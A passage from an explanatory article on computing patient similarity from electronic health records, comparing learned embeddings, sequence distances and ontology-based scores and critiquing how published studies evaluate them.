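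### Triplets of patients

A Mahalanobis distance can only stretch, squash and rotate the data. Neural networks can learn more complicated patterns, and researchers often train them on triplets of patients. Each triplet has an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ with the same label as the anchor, and a negative $n$ with a different label. The triplet loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;d(a,p)-d(a,n)+\text{margin}\bigr)$$

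Suppose the margin is 1, the positive is at a distance of 3 and the negative is at 2.5. The loss is 3 − 2.5 + 1 = 1.5, and training adjusts the network to bring the positive closer and push the negative away. If the distances become 2 and 2.8, the positive is now nearer, but the loss is still 0.2 because the gap is smaller than the margin. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the network.

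Software can create the labels automatically, without a doctor judging whether two patients are alike. *Deep Patient Similarity Learning for Personalized Healthcare* (Suo, Ma and colleagues, 2018) used two years of medical claims from people who were later diagnosed with diabetes, obesity or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. Two patients counted as similar if they developed the same disease and dissimilar if they didn't. The network received only the part of each record from before the diagnosis.

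To test the result, the researchers found each patient's five nearest neighbours and predicted the most common disease among them. Euclidean distance on counts of each code gave the right prediction for 56.6% of patients. The best learned Mahalanobis distance, using the same counts, reached 70.9%, and the network trained with triplet loss reached 77.4%. A second network, which estimated the probability that two patients would develop the same disease, reached 84.4%. Labels therefore improved accuracy even with the simpler formula, and the networks improved it further, perhaps because they also used the order of visits. The gain was largest for COPD. Of the 431 COPD patients in the test set, Euclidean distance identified 120 and the triplet network identified 330.

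This was an easier problem than a hospital would face, because every patient had exactly one of the three diseases. The researchers had removed anyone with more than one. Diabetes and obesity often occur together, and the labels don't show which group a patient with both belongs in.

More recent work still trains on neighbours' outcomes. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares several training objectives on intensive-care records and favours the soft nearest-neighbour loss, which directly rewards neighbourhoods in which patients share an outcome. The final predictions overlapped substantially across objectives, so the researchers also examined the retrieved neighbours themselves.

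### Training on doctors' judgements

Labels can also come from doctors. Sun, Wang and colleagues designed their method partly to learn from doctors' feedback on retrieved patients. They added one method that updates an existing distance when a doctor gives new feedback, without full retraining, and another that combines the distances trained on several doctors' feedback. Combining them is necessary because, as Suo and colleagues note, doctors understand similarity differently depending on the case.

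Collecting doctors' judgements takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of patients. Thirty patients make 435 pairs, and 1,000 patients make 499,500. In *Study on the semi-supervised learning-based patient similarity from heterogeneous electronic medical records*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) asked one expert to score every pair among 30 patients from 0 to 1, then used software to extend those scores to the other patients.

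For each pair, the researchers calculated 12 similarities, covering items such as age, sex, blood tests and phrases in scan reports. They compared diagnoses using the information content of the closest shared ICD-10 category, so the method is partly ontology-guided. They then trained a Mahalanobis distance between pairs, rather than between patients. A new pair gets a high score if its 12 similarities are close to those of a pair that the expert scored highly. Each batch of newly scored pairs then helps to score the next, so an early mistake could spread through all the later batches. The batch sizes imply that 435 judgements were extended to roughly 770,000 pairs.

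The researchers used the scores to find neighbours and classify patients' liver conditions. The best AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.89 for Euclidean distance. The expert's judgement may explain only part of this gain, because the Euclidean version could not use the ICD-10 hierarchy and the learned version also included five scan findings that radiologists had picked out as important for these diseases. The expert could also revise a score after seeing a similarity that the researchers had calculated with hand-set weights, so the expert's scores were not fully independent of that calculation. Only one expert took part, so it is unknown whether another doctor would have given similar scores.

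### Training on the records alone

Most records have no similarity labels, but a network can still learn from them by training to reproduce them. An autoencoder passes each record through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. If a record has 579 numbers and the narrow layer holds only 58, the network can't copy every number and has to use patterns, such as drugs that doctors usually prescribe together. Training reduces the average squared error between the original record and the rebuilt one. The 58 numbers in the narrow layer are the patient's embedding, and software can compare two patients by the distance between their embeddings.

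A denoising autoencoder is a neural network trained to rebuild a record from a damaged copy. For example, the software might replace some of a patient's blood results with other patients' results, so that the network can do well only by working out the likely values from the rest of the record. In 2016, Miotto and colleagues stacked three denoising autoencoders to create Deep Patient, which they trained on about 700,000 patients' records at Mount Sinai in New York. The first layer compressed each record, and the other two re-encoded the result at the same size.

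Rebuilding a record accurately doesn't guarantee useful neighbours. Li, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning for Similar Patients Retrieval From Electronic Health Records*, tested five kinds of autoencoder at two American medical centres. They predicted sudden kidney injury in hospital from a vote among each patient's five nearest neighbours. They measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. These are some of the results from the first centre, in Kansas:

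| What the software compared | Euclidean distance | Best distance trained on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.284 | 0.381 |
| Denoising autoencoder embeddings | 0.364 | 0.385 |
| Robust autoencoder embeddings | 0.344 | 0.412 |

The denoising autoencoder improved on the original records without using any labels. But a trained Mahalanobis distance applied directly to the original records did at least as well. The best result combined a trained distance with a robust autoencoder, which is less sensitive to extreme values. This combination worked less well at the second centre, in Wisconsin, where embeddings rarely improved on the original records once the distance was trained on outcomes.

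One possible reason is the makeup of the records. Doctors diagnose sudden kidney injury from a blood test, but only 14 of the 579 items in the Kansas records were blood tests. The rest were drugs and procedures. An autoencoder could greatly reduce its average error by rebuilding the drugs and procedures well, even if it was inaccurate on the few blood results that mattered most for the kidneys.

### Predicting the next event

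EHR foundation models are large networks that researchers train on huge numbers of records and then adapt to particular tasks. Many of them learn by predicting the next event in a patient's record. The software turns the record into a sequence of codes, such as a diagnosis of heart failure, a prescription for a diuretic and a potassium test. To predict the next code well, the model needs an internal summary of the patient's history so far. This summary is a list of numbers, so it can serve as an embedding.

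*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes Comet, a family of such models with up to a billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. Comet extends a patient's record event by event to simulate possible futures. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models built for a single task. This is good evidence that Comet can predict events, but it doesn't show that patients with similar embeddings are clinically alike.

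How developers feed records into these models also affects what the models learn. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) examines the common practice of joining many patients' records into one long stream and cutting it into equal pieces. With this method, a patient with 10,000 events has 100 times as much influence on training as a patient with 100. Some pieces also contain events from several patients, so the model may use one person's events to predict another's.

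### Embeddings from language models

General-purpose language models can create embeddings without being trained on private records. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, turned each record into a plain list, with lines such as "Pulse rate: 121" and "Chest x-ray". They then used a language model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to convert the list into an embedding. They compared this method with an EHR foundation model (CLMBR-T-Base), an older and smaller language model trained on medical text (BioClinicalBERT), and a simple model based on how often each code appeared. The table gives average AUROCs for 15 tasks on Stanford patients, such as predicting readmission or a new diagnosis, and for 25 tasks on volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large research database.

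| Method | Stanford | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of codes | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| EHR foundation model | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| BioClinicalBERT embeddings | 0.705 | 0.719 |

On Stanford patients, Qwen3 tied with a foundation model trained on 2.57 million Stanford records. Joining the two models' embeddings raised the AUROC to 0.788, so each contained information that the other lacked. In Britain, the foundation model could use only 16% of the medical codes, while Qwen3 could use any code with a description in words. But Qwen3 took almost 22 hours to process the Stanford data, compared with six minutes for the foundation model.

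Counting codes did slightly better than either on the Stanford data, although the margins of error overlapped. The count-based model also used an ontology, so each code counted toward the broader categories above it. It did worse with few training examples, where embeddings helped most.

Hegselmann and colleagues fed the embeddings into a classifier, so their results don't directly show how well embeddings find similar patients. A classifier can learn which numbers in an embedding matter for a task and ignore the rest, whereas plain cosine similarity uses all of them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, for example, compares children with heart disease by the cosine between their embeddings.

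The embedding also depends on the question, so the same patient may have different nearest neighbours for different questions. The researchers gave Qwen3 an instruction with each record, such as one to find information on whether the patient would stay in hospital for more than seven days. Performance fell slightly with a generic instruction and further with none.

Another option is to embed parts of the record separately. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* describes a system for blood cancers that searches more than 2,000 past decisions by tumour boards, the meetings where specialists discuss cancer patients. It embeds parts of each case separately, including the patient's history, diagnosis and therapy, so a doctor whose patient has had unusual treatment can look for similar treatment histories even if the diagnoses differ. Zelina et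 al. (2026), in *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, keep an embedding for every record and compare patients by their whole sets of embeddings. The next section returns to this method.

### Comparing events and measurements over time

Language-model embeddings seem to make little use of timing. When Hegselmann and colleagues added dates to their lists, the AUROC on Stanford patients fell from 0.769 to 0.765. Researchers who want similarity to reflect timing can compare sequences directly.

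Edit distance measures how much editing it takes to turn one sequence of events into another. *Sequential Data–Based Patient Similarity Framework for Patient Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used it for people who had had heart attacks. Adding or deleting an event adds 1 to the distance, and moving an event adds 0.5 for each day. In the paper's example, one patient has events A, B, C and D on days 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has A, B and C on days 2, 5 and 8. Moving A adds 0.5, moving B adds 1.5 and deleting D adds 1. Moving C by five days adds 2.5, which gives the published total of 5.5. But deleting C and adding it back on day 8 adds only 2, so the true minimum is 5. Under these rules, a delay of more than four days never adds more than a delay of four, so an operation two weeks late counts the same as one five days late.

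The events in these sequences were tests, scans and procedures. Two patients can therefore look alike because their doctors ordered the same things in the same order, whatever the tests found. The researchers also compared the test results, using a method called dynamic time warping.

Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses two series to line them up as closely as possible. Suppose one patient's daily kidney readings are 1, 2, 3, 3 and another's are 1, 1, 2, 3. Comparing them day by day gives differences of 0, 1, 1 and 0. Dynamic time warping matches the first patient's 1 to both of the second patient's 1s, and both of the first patient's 3s to the second patient's 3, so the distance is zero. This matching is useful when two people have the same illness and one reached hospital a day later. But it can hide how fast someone is getting worse. Unless the designers limit the stretching,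 a patient whose kidneys fail in two days can match one whose kidneys fail over two weeks.

It is also slow, because the computer fills in a grid with a cell for every pairing of one patient's readings with the other's. Two series of 500 readings need 250,000 cells. Sana, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Similarity Computation for Clinical Decision Support*, applied the method to 18 intensive-care series in 4,418 patients. Comparing every pair of patients would take about 176 million series comparisons. They instead grouped patients by basic facts such as age and weight, compared series only within the index patient's group, and spread the work across several processors. This cut the running time by up to 40%.

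Their data were also incomplete, as only 2,022 of the 4,418 patients had any heart-rate series. Some of the 18 series record settings that staff chose, such as the heart rate that triggers an alarm, rather than measurements of the patient.

A longer history doesn't always give better matches. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares an embedding of a patient's whole sequence of visits with an overlap score, Jaccard similarity, for the last two visits. This score is the number of medical concepts two patients share divided by the number that either has. If each patient has four concepts and they share two, it is 2/6, or 0.33. Retrieving patients by this score gave better predictions of death and readmission, and was about 19% faster. The paper suggests that embeddings can place conditions close together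 because their meanings are related even when their risks are very different, as with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and septic shock, which is much more likely to kill.

### Searching millions of patients

The simplest way to find nearest neighbours is to compare the index patient with everyone in the database. With 10 million patients and 768 numbers in each embedding, one search takes about 7.7 billion multiplications. Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of these comparisons by organising the embeddings in advance.

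One approach divides the database into clusters and searches only those closest to the index patient. Another, called hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW), links each patient to a limited number of similar ones and adds layers on top, each with fewer patients than the one below. A search begins in the top layer and moves from patient to patient, always following the link that leads closest to the index patient. When no link leads closer, the search drops down a layer and continues. The upper layers allow long jumps across the database, and the bottom layer, which contains every patient, allows small steps at the end. The search visits only a tiny share of patients, so it can miss some of the true nearest neighbours.

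*Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* describes a system that uses such a search to choose examples for a language model. The system finds the 50 most similar patients with the FAISS search library. It then gives the language model the records of one or two who had the outcome, such as readmission, and one or two who didn't. This keeps the examples balanced even if 45 of the 50 patients didn't have the outcome.

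In 2025, researchers tested HNSW on public hospital records from Boston. They created embeddings by combining patients' codes with notes processed by ClinicalBERT (listed as BioClinicalBERT in the table above). On a database of 46,520 patients, they reported an average F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for a model trained on research papers instead of clinical notes. On a database of 299,712 patients, the F1 score was 0.76 and each search took less than 10 milliseconds, excluding the time to create the index patient's embedding.

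A match counted as correct if both patients had the same main diagnosis, which was type 2 diabetes, heart failure or sepsis. By this standard, a 30-year-old with newly diagnosed diabetes is a correct match for an 80-year-old who has lost a leg to it. The researchers removed the codes for these diagnoses from the input but kept the drug lists and notes, so a prescription for metformin, a common diabetes drug, or a note that mentions diabetes would largely reveal the diagnosis.

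The F1 scores also don't fit the description of the test. Each search returned 100 patients, but the smaller database had 7,527 people with diabetes. Even if all 100 had diabetes, recall would be about 1.3% and the F1 score would be below 0.03. The published scores must come from a different calculation, and they are hard to interpret without knowing what it was.

The speed is easier to believe, but it may not matter much at this scale. The combined embeddings had 256 numbers each, so checking all 299,712 patients would take about 77 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a second. Approximate search is more useful with tens of millions of patients or many doctors searching at once.

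### What the training target leaves out

The researchers who tested HNSW on the Boston records trained their embeddings to predict death in hospital, then checked whether neighbours had the same diagnosis. These goals differ because placing a patient with sepsis next to an equally sick patient with heart failure can improve predictions of death. Wang, Wang and colleagues avoided this mismatch in their heart-attack study by choosing separate weights for death and readmission, so two patients could be close neighbours for one prediction and far apart for the other.

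*VISTA Architect* (2026), a system for tumour boards, uses the same idea. Its developers say that it matches patients according to the question being asked, rather than trying to maximise a single overall similarity. For a question about the side effects of a new drug combination, the relevant patients are those whose tumours have the same genetic drivers. For a question about surgery after a failed treatment, they are those with a similar treatment history, and for one about unusual symptoms, they are those whose notes describe similar symptoms.

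Training on the records alone, without labels, also has a target. An autoencoder reduces its error most by reconstructing whatever varies most across the record, and a next-event model improves by predicting what hospitals record next. If a hospital orders a chest X-ray for almost everyone it admits, predicting the X-ray improves the model's score whether or not the order reflects the patient's health.

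Training can also remove information that was in the original record. In the data Suo and colleagues used, two people who developed COPD counted as similar even if one also had lupus. Moving such a pair closer together lowers the triplet loss until the margin is met, so training tends to erase signs of lupus unless they help to separate diabetes, obesity and COPD. A search of those embeddings for patients like the woman with lupus could return people with a similar risk of COPD, none of whom have lupus.

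## How the two kinds differ, and how either is checked

If the woman's lupus is in her record, an ontology score, by contrast, would count it toward every match, whatever outcome the hospital wants to predict.

| | Ontology-guided score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Coded records, a hierarchy and counts of each concept | Many records, often with outcomes or doctors' judgements |
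| What it can use | Findings that have codes | Codes, measurements, notes and timing |
| Explaining a match | Software can list the matching concepts | Easy with one weight per item, hard with an embedding |
| Rare conditions | One published description can be enough | Few examples to learn from |
| New codes | Editors have to place them in the hierarchy | Developers usually have to retrain the model |
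| New treatments | No effect on the hierarchy | Weights may reflect outcomes under old treatments |

In 2020, for example, the World Health Organization gave COVID-19 a new emergency code, U07.1, in a chapter for special purposes, separate from the chapters for infections and lung diseases. A score that used only the ICD-10 hierarchy would have shown no similarity between COVID-19 and other viral pneumonias. A model trained on older records would have had no embedding for the code, although a language model could have used the code's written description.

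Changes in treatment mostly affect learned scores. Suppose a distance trained on deaths gives a heavy weight to a disease that killed most patients who had it. If a new drug makes the disease survivable, the weight becomes wrong, and the hospital has to wait for new outcomes before it can retrain the score.

Rare diseases cause a different problem for learned scores. *INDIGENA* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) describes this problem in software that looks for the gene behind a disease. Most earlier methods learned an embedding for each disease, so they couldn't handle a new disease without retraining. They also beat ontology measures such as Resnik only when their training included known links between genes and diseases, which a model can memorise. INDIGENA instead learns an embedding for each abnormality and combines them with the best-match average, so it can handle new combinations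 of known abnormalities. In tests that matched human diseases to mice with altered genes, it did significantly better than the ontology measures on diseases kept out of training.

### Two heart diseases that need different drugs

Hypertrophic and dilated cardiomyopathy scored 0.80 on the Lin measure in the earlier example, but a drug that helps one can harm the other. Doctors often prescribe ACE inhibitors for dilated cardiomyopathy because they widen the blood vessels, so the weakened heart pumps against less resistance. In the obstructive form of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, widening the vessels lets the heart's main chamber empty further, which brings its thickened walls closer together and can worsen the obstruction. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology advise in their 2024 guideline that stopping such drugs may be reasonable when the obstruction causes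 symptoms.

Conversely, verapamil can relieve an obstruction because it makes the heart contract less forcefully, but that effect is dangerous for someone whose heart already pumps weakly. Beta-blockers, however, are a standard treatment for both diseases. Patients with one disease can therefore be a useful guide to treating the other for some drugs, but a clinician cannot tell which ones from a score of 0.80.

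The layout of ICD-10 makes this worse. It lists obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the non-obstructive form and dilated cardiomyopathy at the same level under I42. A measure that uses only the hierarchy therefore puts the obstructive form as close to dilated cardiomyopathy as to the non-obstructive form of the same disease.

A learned score might separate the two diseases. *xMICD* (2026), a paper on representing diagnosis codes, points out that embeddings may reflect patterns, missing from the hierarchy, in how codes occur together. Patients with the two diseases tend to receive different drugs, so a model trained on prescriptions could separate them. Training on outcomes is less likely to reveal the harm from ACE inhibitors, because doctors tend not to give these drugs to patients with a known obstruction, which leaves few examples of the harm in the data.

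### Two patients with the same risk of death

A score trained on deaths can match a patient with sepsis to one with heart failure if both have a 20% risk of dying in hospital. The match is reasonable for predicting deaths but could be disastrous for choosing a treatment. Doctors give patients with sepsis antibiotics and often a lot of fluid, while many patients with worsening heart failure need drugs that remove fluid. An ontology score would rate these two patients as less similar, because ICD-10 classifies sepsis as an infection and heart failure as a disease of the circulation.

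Measuring the accuracy of predictions would not reveal this problem. *A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) illustrates this with two sets of embeddings that both predict an outcome with an AUROC of 0.95, although one keeps two kinds of anaemia apart and the other mixes them together. The paper proposes checking embeddings against the original records, without using outcomes. Its score measures, among other things, whether patients who are close in the embeddings were also close in the original data.

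They tried this on four sets of blood counts. In 500 records from Iraq, a neural network called TransTab scored over 125% higher than principal component analysis, a standard way to condense many measurements into a few. In the largest set, which had 30,000 records, principal component analysis scored 39.7% higher than TransTab. A method that preserves similarity well at one hospital may therefore do badly at another.

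The experiments did not measure predictions, so the two sets of embeddings with equal AUROCs are only an illustration. The check also treats distances in the original records as correct, although they depend on choices such as how to scale each blood test. A score trained on outcomes is meant to differ from those distances, so a poor result on the check doesn't always mean the score is faulty.

### Using a hierarchy in training

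Some researchers combine the two approaches. In GRAM, a 2017 model by Choi and colleagues, the embedding of each code is a weighted average:

$$g_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,e_j$$

Each $e_j$ is a list of numbers, either for code $i$ itself or for one of the broader concepts above it. The model learns these lists and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which add up to 1. If only three patients have a certain form of cardiomyopathy, the model can't learn much from them alone, but that form's embedding can also use what the model learns from other patients with cardiomyopathy.

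*OC-Distill* (Liang, Jo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer hybrid, a network trained on the vital signs of intensive-care patients. The training uses contrastive learning, in which software makes two altered copies of each patient's readings, for example by hiding some of the hours. It places the two copies close together and pushes all other patients away. Normally the push is equally strong for all of them, but *OC-Distill* uses a weaker push between patients with related diagnoses.

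To compare two codes, take a list of both codes and every category above either one. The score is the share of the list that the codes have in common. In ICD-10, dilated and obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy share a chapter, a block of codes and the category I42. Adding the two codes themselves makes five entries, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. A best-match average of these scores gives a similarity $s$ for each pair of patients, and the force between them is multiplied by $(1-s)^5$. If one patient has only the first diagnosis and the other only the second, the multiplier is $0.4^5$, or about 0.01. Because the ontology rates the two diagnoses as similar, training the hybrid would do almost nothing to separate these patients, even though they may need different drugs.

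The researchers used the network to predict in-hospital deaths from the first 48 hours of readings. The table compares AUROCs when training ignored diagnoses, counted exact code matches, or used the ICD hierarchy.

| Share of outcomes used | No diagnoses | Exact matches | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.673 |
| 5% | 0.723 | 0.731 | 0.750 |
| 10% | 0.728 | 0.741 | 0.757 |
| 100% | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.789 |

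The hierarchy helped most when the researchers used only 1% of the outcomes, from about 170 stays. One reason it beat exact matching is that nearly half of patient pairs had no code in common, while fewer than 4% had a hierarchy score of zero. When the researchers used all the outcomes, the differences were well within the margin of error. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because the researchers retrained the whole network for it, instead of only a final classifier. Still, the results suggest that a hierarchy is most useful to a hospital with few recorded outcomes.

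### What counts as a correct match

To say that one score finds better matches than another, researchers need some way to decide which patients are really alike. They mostly use shared diagnoses, shared outcomes or clinicians' opinions.

Checking whether similar patients share diagnoses is easy, but it doesn't account for severity, as in the Boston test. It also favours scores that use diagnosis codes. Liang and colleagues, for example, found that patients and their nearest neighbours had slightly more similar diagnoses than random pairs did. Some difference was to be expected, because they measured it with the same hierarchy score that had guided the training.

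Whether two patients have the same outcome depends partly on luck. Suppose the index patient and a past patient each had a 20% risk of dying. Both would die 4% of the time and both would survive 64% of the time, so their outcomes would match 68% of the time. If the past patient's risk was only 1%, their outcomes would match 79% of the time, because both would usually survive. Judging similarity by shared outcomes would therefore rate a much healthier patient as a better match than one with the same risk. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking whether death rates among groups of neighbours are well calibrated, rather than scoring one pair at a time.

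The method of scoring can also mislead. *Using Domain Knowledge and Data-Driven Insights for Patient Similarity Analytics* (Oei, Fang and colleagues, 2021) describes D3K, a score for people in Singapore with diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal cholesterol. Systolic blood pressures of 125 and 175 are equally far from 150, but D3K groups measurements according to clinical guidelines, under which 150 and 175 are both high. On blood pressure alone, it would give 150 and 175 a similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.50 for 150 and 125. Its weights were learned from two physicians' judgements of which patients were alike.

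The researchers retrieved ten neighbours for each test patient and checked which of them had the same outcome. The outcome was whether the patient developed a complication in the large blood vessels, such as a heart attack, within five years. They compared D3K with Euclidean distance and with locally supervised metric learning, the method from the previous section that trains a distance on outcomes. These are the results for three of their seven groups of patients, where 1 is the best possible score:

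| Patients' conditions | D3K | Euclidean distance | Distance trained on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure only | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.923 |
| Diabetes and abnormal cholesterol | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| All three | 0.831 | 0.809 | 0.781 |

D3K did best in all seven groups. The outcome-trained distance did worse than Euclidean distance in six of them, even though the test used the same outcome it was trained on.

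But these scores are a poor measure of how many neighbours had the right outcome. The measure, called normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives 1 point for a correct neighbour in first place, 0.63 for one in second place, 0.5 for one in third place, and so on. It then divides the total by the most points the same ten neighbours could earn in any order. In the paper's example, the index patient had a complication, but only three of D3K's ten neighbours did. They were in first, third and fifth place, which gives 1.89 out of a possible 2.13, or 0.89. A list with one correct neighbour in first place and nine wrong ones would score 1, the maximum.

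Most patients had no complication, so even random neighbours would often have the same outcome as the patient. The paper also includes the complication among the variables in each patient's profile, so the test was circular if D3K used that variable to find neighbours.

### How far clinicians agree

Asking clinicians to judge similarity avoids some of these problems, but they often disagree. The two physicians who labelled pairs of patients to train D3K disagreed on 395 of 2,240 pairs (18%), although they only had to choose between similar and dissimilar. Oei and colleagues discarded those pairs and trained D3K only on the clearer cases.

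Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To test D3K, Oei and colleagues took its ten best matches for each of 80 patients and mixed them with ten random patients. Two physicians then picked the ten most similar from each set of 20. Because each physician picked half the patients, they would agree on 50% by chance, so their kappa of 0.66 means they agreed on about 83%. Both agreed more with D3K than with each other, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.86. This is not surprising if they were the same physicians who had labelled the training pairs.

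Telling a close match from a random patient is also fairly easy. In *Evaluation of data processing pipelines on real-world electronic health records data*, Pikoula, Kallis and colleagues (2023) set a harder task using the records of about 30,000 British patients with COPD. They processed the same 16 items in four ways, one of them an autoencoder, and found each patient's closest match under each method. Two lung specialists then ranked the four matches for each of 125 patients, without knowing which method had produced each one.

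The specialists' agreement on each method's ranking, measured by kappa, was between 0.13 and 0.24. Kappa was between 0.20 and 0.34 on whether a given method's match was the best of the four, and as low as 0.02 on whether it was the worst. The paper's abstract calls this agreement moderate, but on the scale the researchers cite, these values are slight or fair.

The four methods also emphasised very different patient characteristics, though no one had intended this. The patients that the autoencoder rated as most similar almost always matched on atopy, a tendency to allergies, but their lung function varied 69% as much as in the whole group. In another method, lung function had the most influence. When the researchers used each method to sort patients into groups, the results from some pairs of methods differed for more than 40% of the patients.

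Some disagreement between experts comes from different ideas of what similarity is. *Findings from the PM4Onco Workshop on Determining Patient Similarity Search Strategies*, by Manuilova, Weise and colleagues, describes a German workshop held in March 2025. Seventeen clinicians, bioinformaticians and data scientists each searched 20 artificial cancer records for the five patients most like an index patient, with no set criteria. Three approaches emerged. One relied on an exact mutation match, another on similar past treatments, disease stage and drug resistance, and the third on clinical facts combined with broader patterns of genetic change. Participants also treated tumour type as essential, because the same mutation in lung and breast cancer rarely calls for comparable treatment.

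### A test on breast-cancer notes

In a January 2026 study, Zelina et al. asked clinicians about ten kinds of similarity separately. They had 152,552 records from 4,267 Czech breast-cancer patients, about 36 per patient. Their software split each note into parts, such as medication or family history, and could keep only the parts relevant to one kind of similarity. It then made an embedding of each note and represented each patient as a table with one row per note.

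The researchers compared these tables in three ways. The first finds the best match for each note among the other patient's notes and averages the results, similar to the best-match average for codes. The second matches the notes in chronological order, as dynamic time warping does. The third, the RV coefficient, measures how strongly the two tables as a whole are correlated. Using these methods with different embeddings, and with or without filtering the notes, gave 42 combinations.

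Three clinicians compared each of ten index patients with five others, rating every kind of similarity from 0 to 10. The researchers then checked whether the software put the five patients in the same order as the clinicians' average ratings. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of patients is in the same order, 0 if half are, and −1 if none are. These are the results for the combination listed first among the best:

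| Kind of similarity | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Treatment type, such as chemotherapy or surgery | 0.62 |
| Family history | 0.62 |
| Treatment strategy, such as palliative care | 0.47 |
| Type of tumour | 0.37 |
| Allergies | 0.34 |
| Side effects | 0.23 |
| Medical history | 0.16 |
| Age | 0.15 |
| Medication | 0.15 |
| Social history | 0.05 |

The average was 0.31, so about two-thirds of pairs were in the right order. The researchers describe the results for the bottom six kinds as mostly random. Age did badly because the notes did not include it. For allergies, side effects and social history, the clinicians also disagreed with each other, so the software had no reliable answer to match.

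The researchers suggest in the abstract that the method could be used to warn doctors about toxic treatments, but their results for side effects don't support this. Although another combination reached 0.47 for side effects, they tested 42 combinations on the same 50 pairs of patients, so some high scores would occur by luck. They acknowledge that their results lack robust statistical significance.

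More advanced embeddings did not help much. The combination in the table used latent semantic analysis, an older method that relies on which words tend to occur in the same texts. None of the ten best combinations used a modern language model alone. The study may have favoured the older method, though, because the researchers had also used it to choose the five patients for each comparison.

### Choosing a test to fit the purpose

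*Recommendations for patient similarity classes* presents classes proposed at a 2019 American Medical Informatics Association workshop, which can help researchers choose a suitable test. According to *A Novel Patient Similarity Network (PSN) Framework Based on Multi-Model Deep Learning*, feature similarity compares patients over a short period, outcome similarity compares what happens to them later, and exposure similarity compares their treatments and other influences on their health. For example, a team recruiting for a trial of a drug for people whose earlier treatments have failed needs exposure similarity, so checking whether the retrieved patients all survived would be a poor test of its software.

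Cancer researchers usually measure patient similarity to classify tumours. Of the 137 studies that Manuilova and colleagues reviewed in 2025, about half aimed to identify subtypes of cancer, and only five focused on supporting clinical decisions. Two-thirds of the studies used data on gene activity, and only two used semantic similarity, the group that includes ontology measures. The reviewers concluded that no single measure can capture every way in which patients are related, so researchers should choose one to suit their purpose.

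## Finding a cohort of similar patients

The most basic use of similarity is to collect a group of past patients, called a cohort, and look at what happened to them. One way to choose the group is to write rules, such as "women over 50 with heart failure, lupus and less than half of normal kidney function". The other is to keep the past patients with the highest similarity scores.

*It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, 2019) gives a full set of rules for selecting a cohort. A doctor asked whether people with slightly raised free light chains, which are fragments of antibodies in the blood, go on to develop blood cancer. The team looked for adults with no history of blood cancer whose first test showed a kappa light chain level from 2.1 to 5.0 or a lambda level from 2.7 to 5.0, with a normal ratio between the two. They found 760 and compared them with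 1,012 people with normal results. The group with raised levels developed significantly more blood cancer over time.

Readers can check these rules for mistakes. The comparison group excluded people who had ever had any cancer, but the group with raised levels excluded only those who had had blood cancer. A breast cancer survivor could therefore enter only the group with raised levels, and chemotherapy can cause leukaemia. The blood cancer codes also included D47, which covers monoclonal gammopathy. Doctors find this condition with related blood tests, and it usually never becomes cancer. The result held after the team matched patients on earlier diagnoses, which may have fixed the first problem but not the second.

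Rules use fixed cutoffs, so a patient with a kappa level of 2.0 can fall in a different group from one with a level of 2.1. Adding rules also shrinks the cohort quickly. Suppose a database has 60,000 people with heart failure, of whom 120 also have lupus. Requiring poor kidney function might leave 40, and also requiring women within five years of the index patient's age might leave eight. Someone then has to make a visible choice about which rule to relax.

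Ranking patients by score doesn't run out of matches, but the cut-off is arbitrary. If the 50th patient scores 0.71 and the 51st scores 0.70, there is no medical reason to count one and ignore the other. A close match on some items can also make up for a mismatch on others, so a patient without lupus can rank highly because of similar age, heart function and drugs. A doctor who sees only "50 similar patients" can't tell how many of them have lupus.

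### The search for children with lupus

The best-known bedside search of past records used rules and took one doctor less than four hours. *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era* (Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland, 2011) describes a 13-year-old girl with lupus at Stanford's children's hospital. Her kidneys were leaking large amounts of protein, her pancreas was inflamed, and she had antiphospholipid antibodies, which can cause blood clots. An anticoagulant would make a clot less likely but could cause bleeding. The doctors found no studies of patients like her. According to Digitale (2011), Frankovich's colleagues thought the drug probably wasn't necessary but had little evidence for this.

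Frankovich had access to a research database of 98 children with lupus whom her division had treated between October 2004 and July 2009. The search used keywords such as "thrombosis" and "pancreatitis", and the sentences around each match were checked manually. Ten of the children had developed clots. The table gives the published counts and relative risks; the third column was calculated by subtraction.

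| Risk factor | Clots in children with it | Clots in the rest | Published relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
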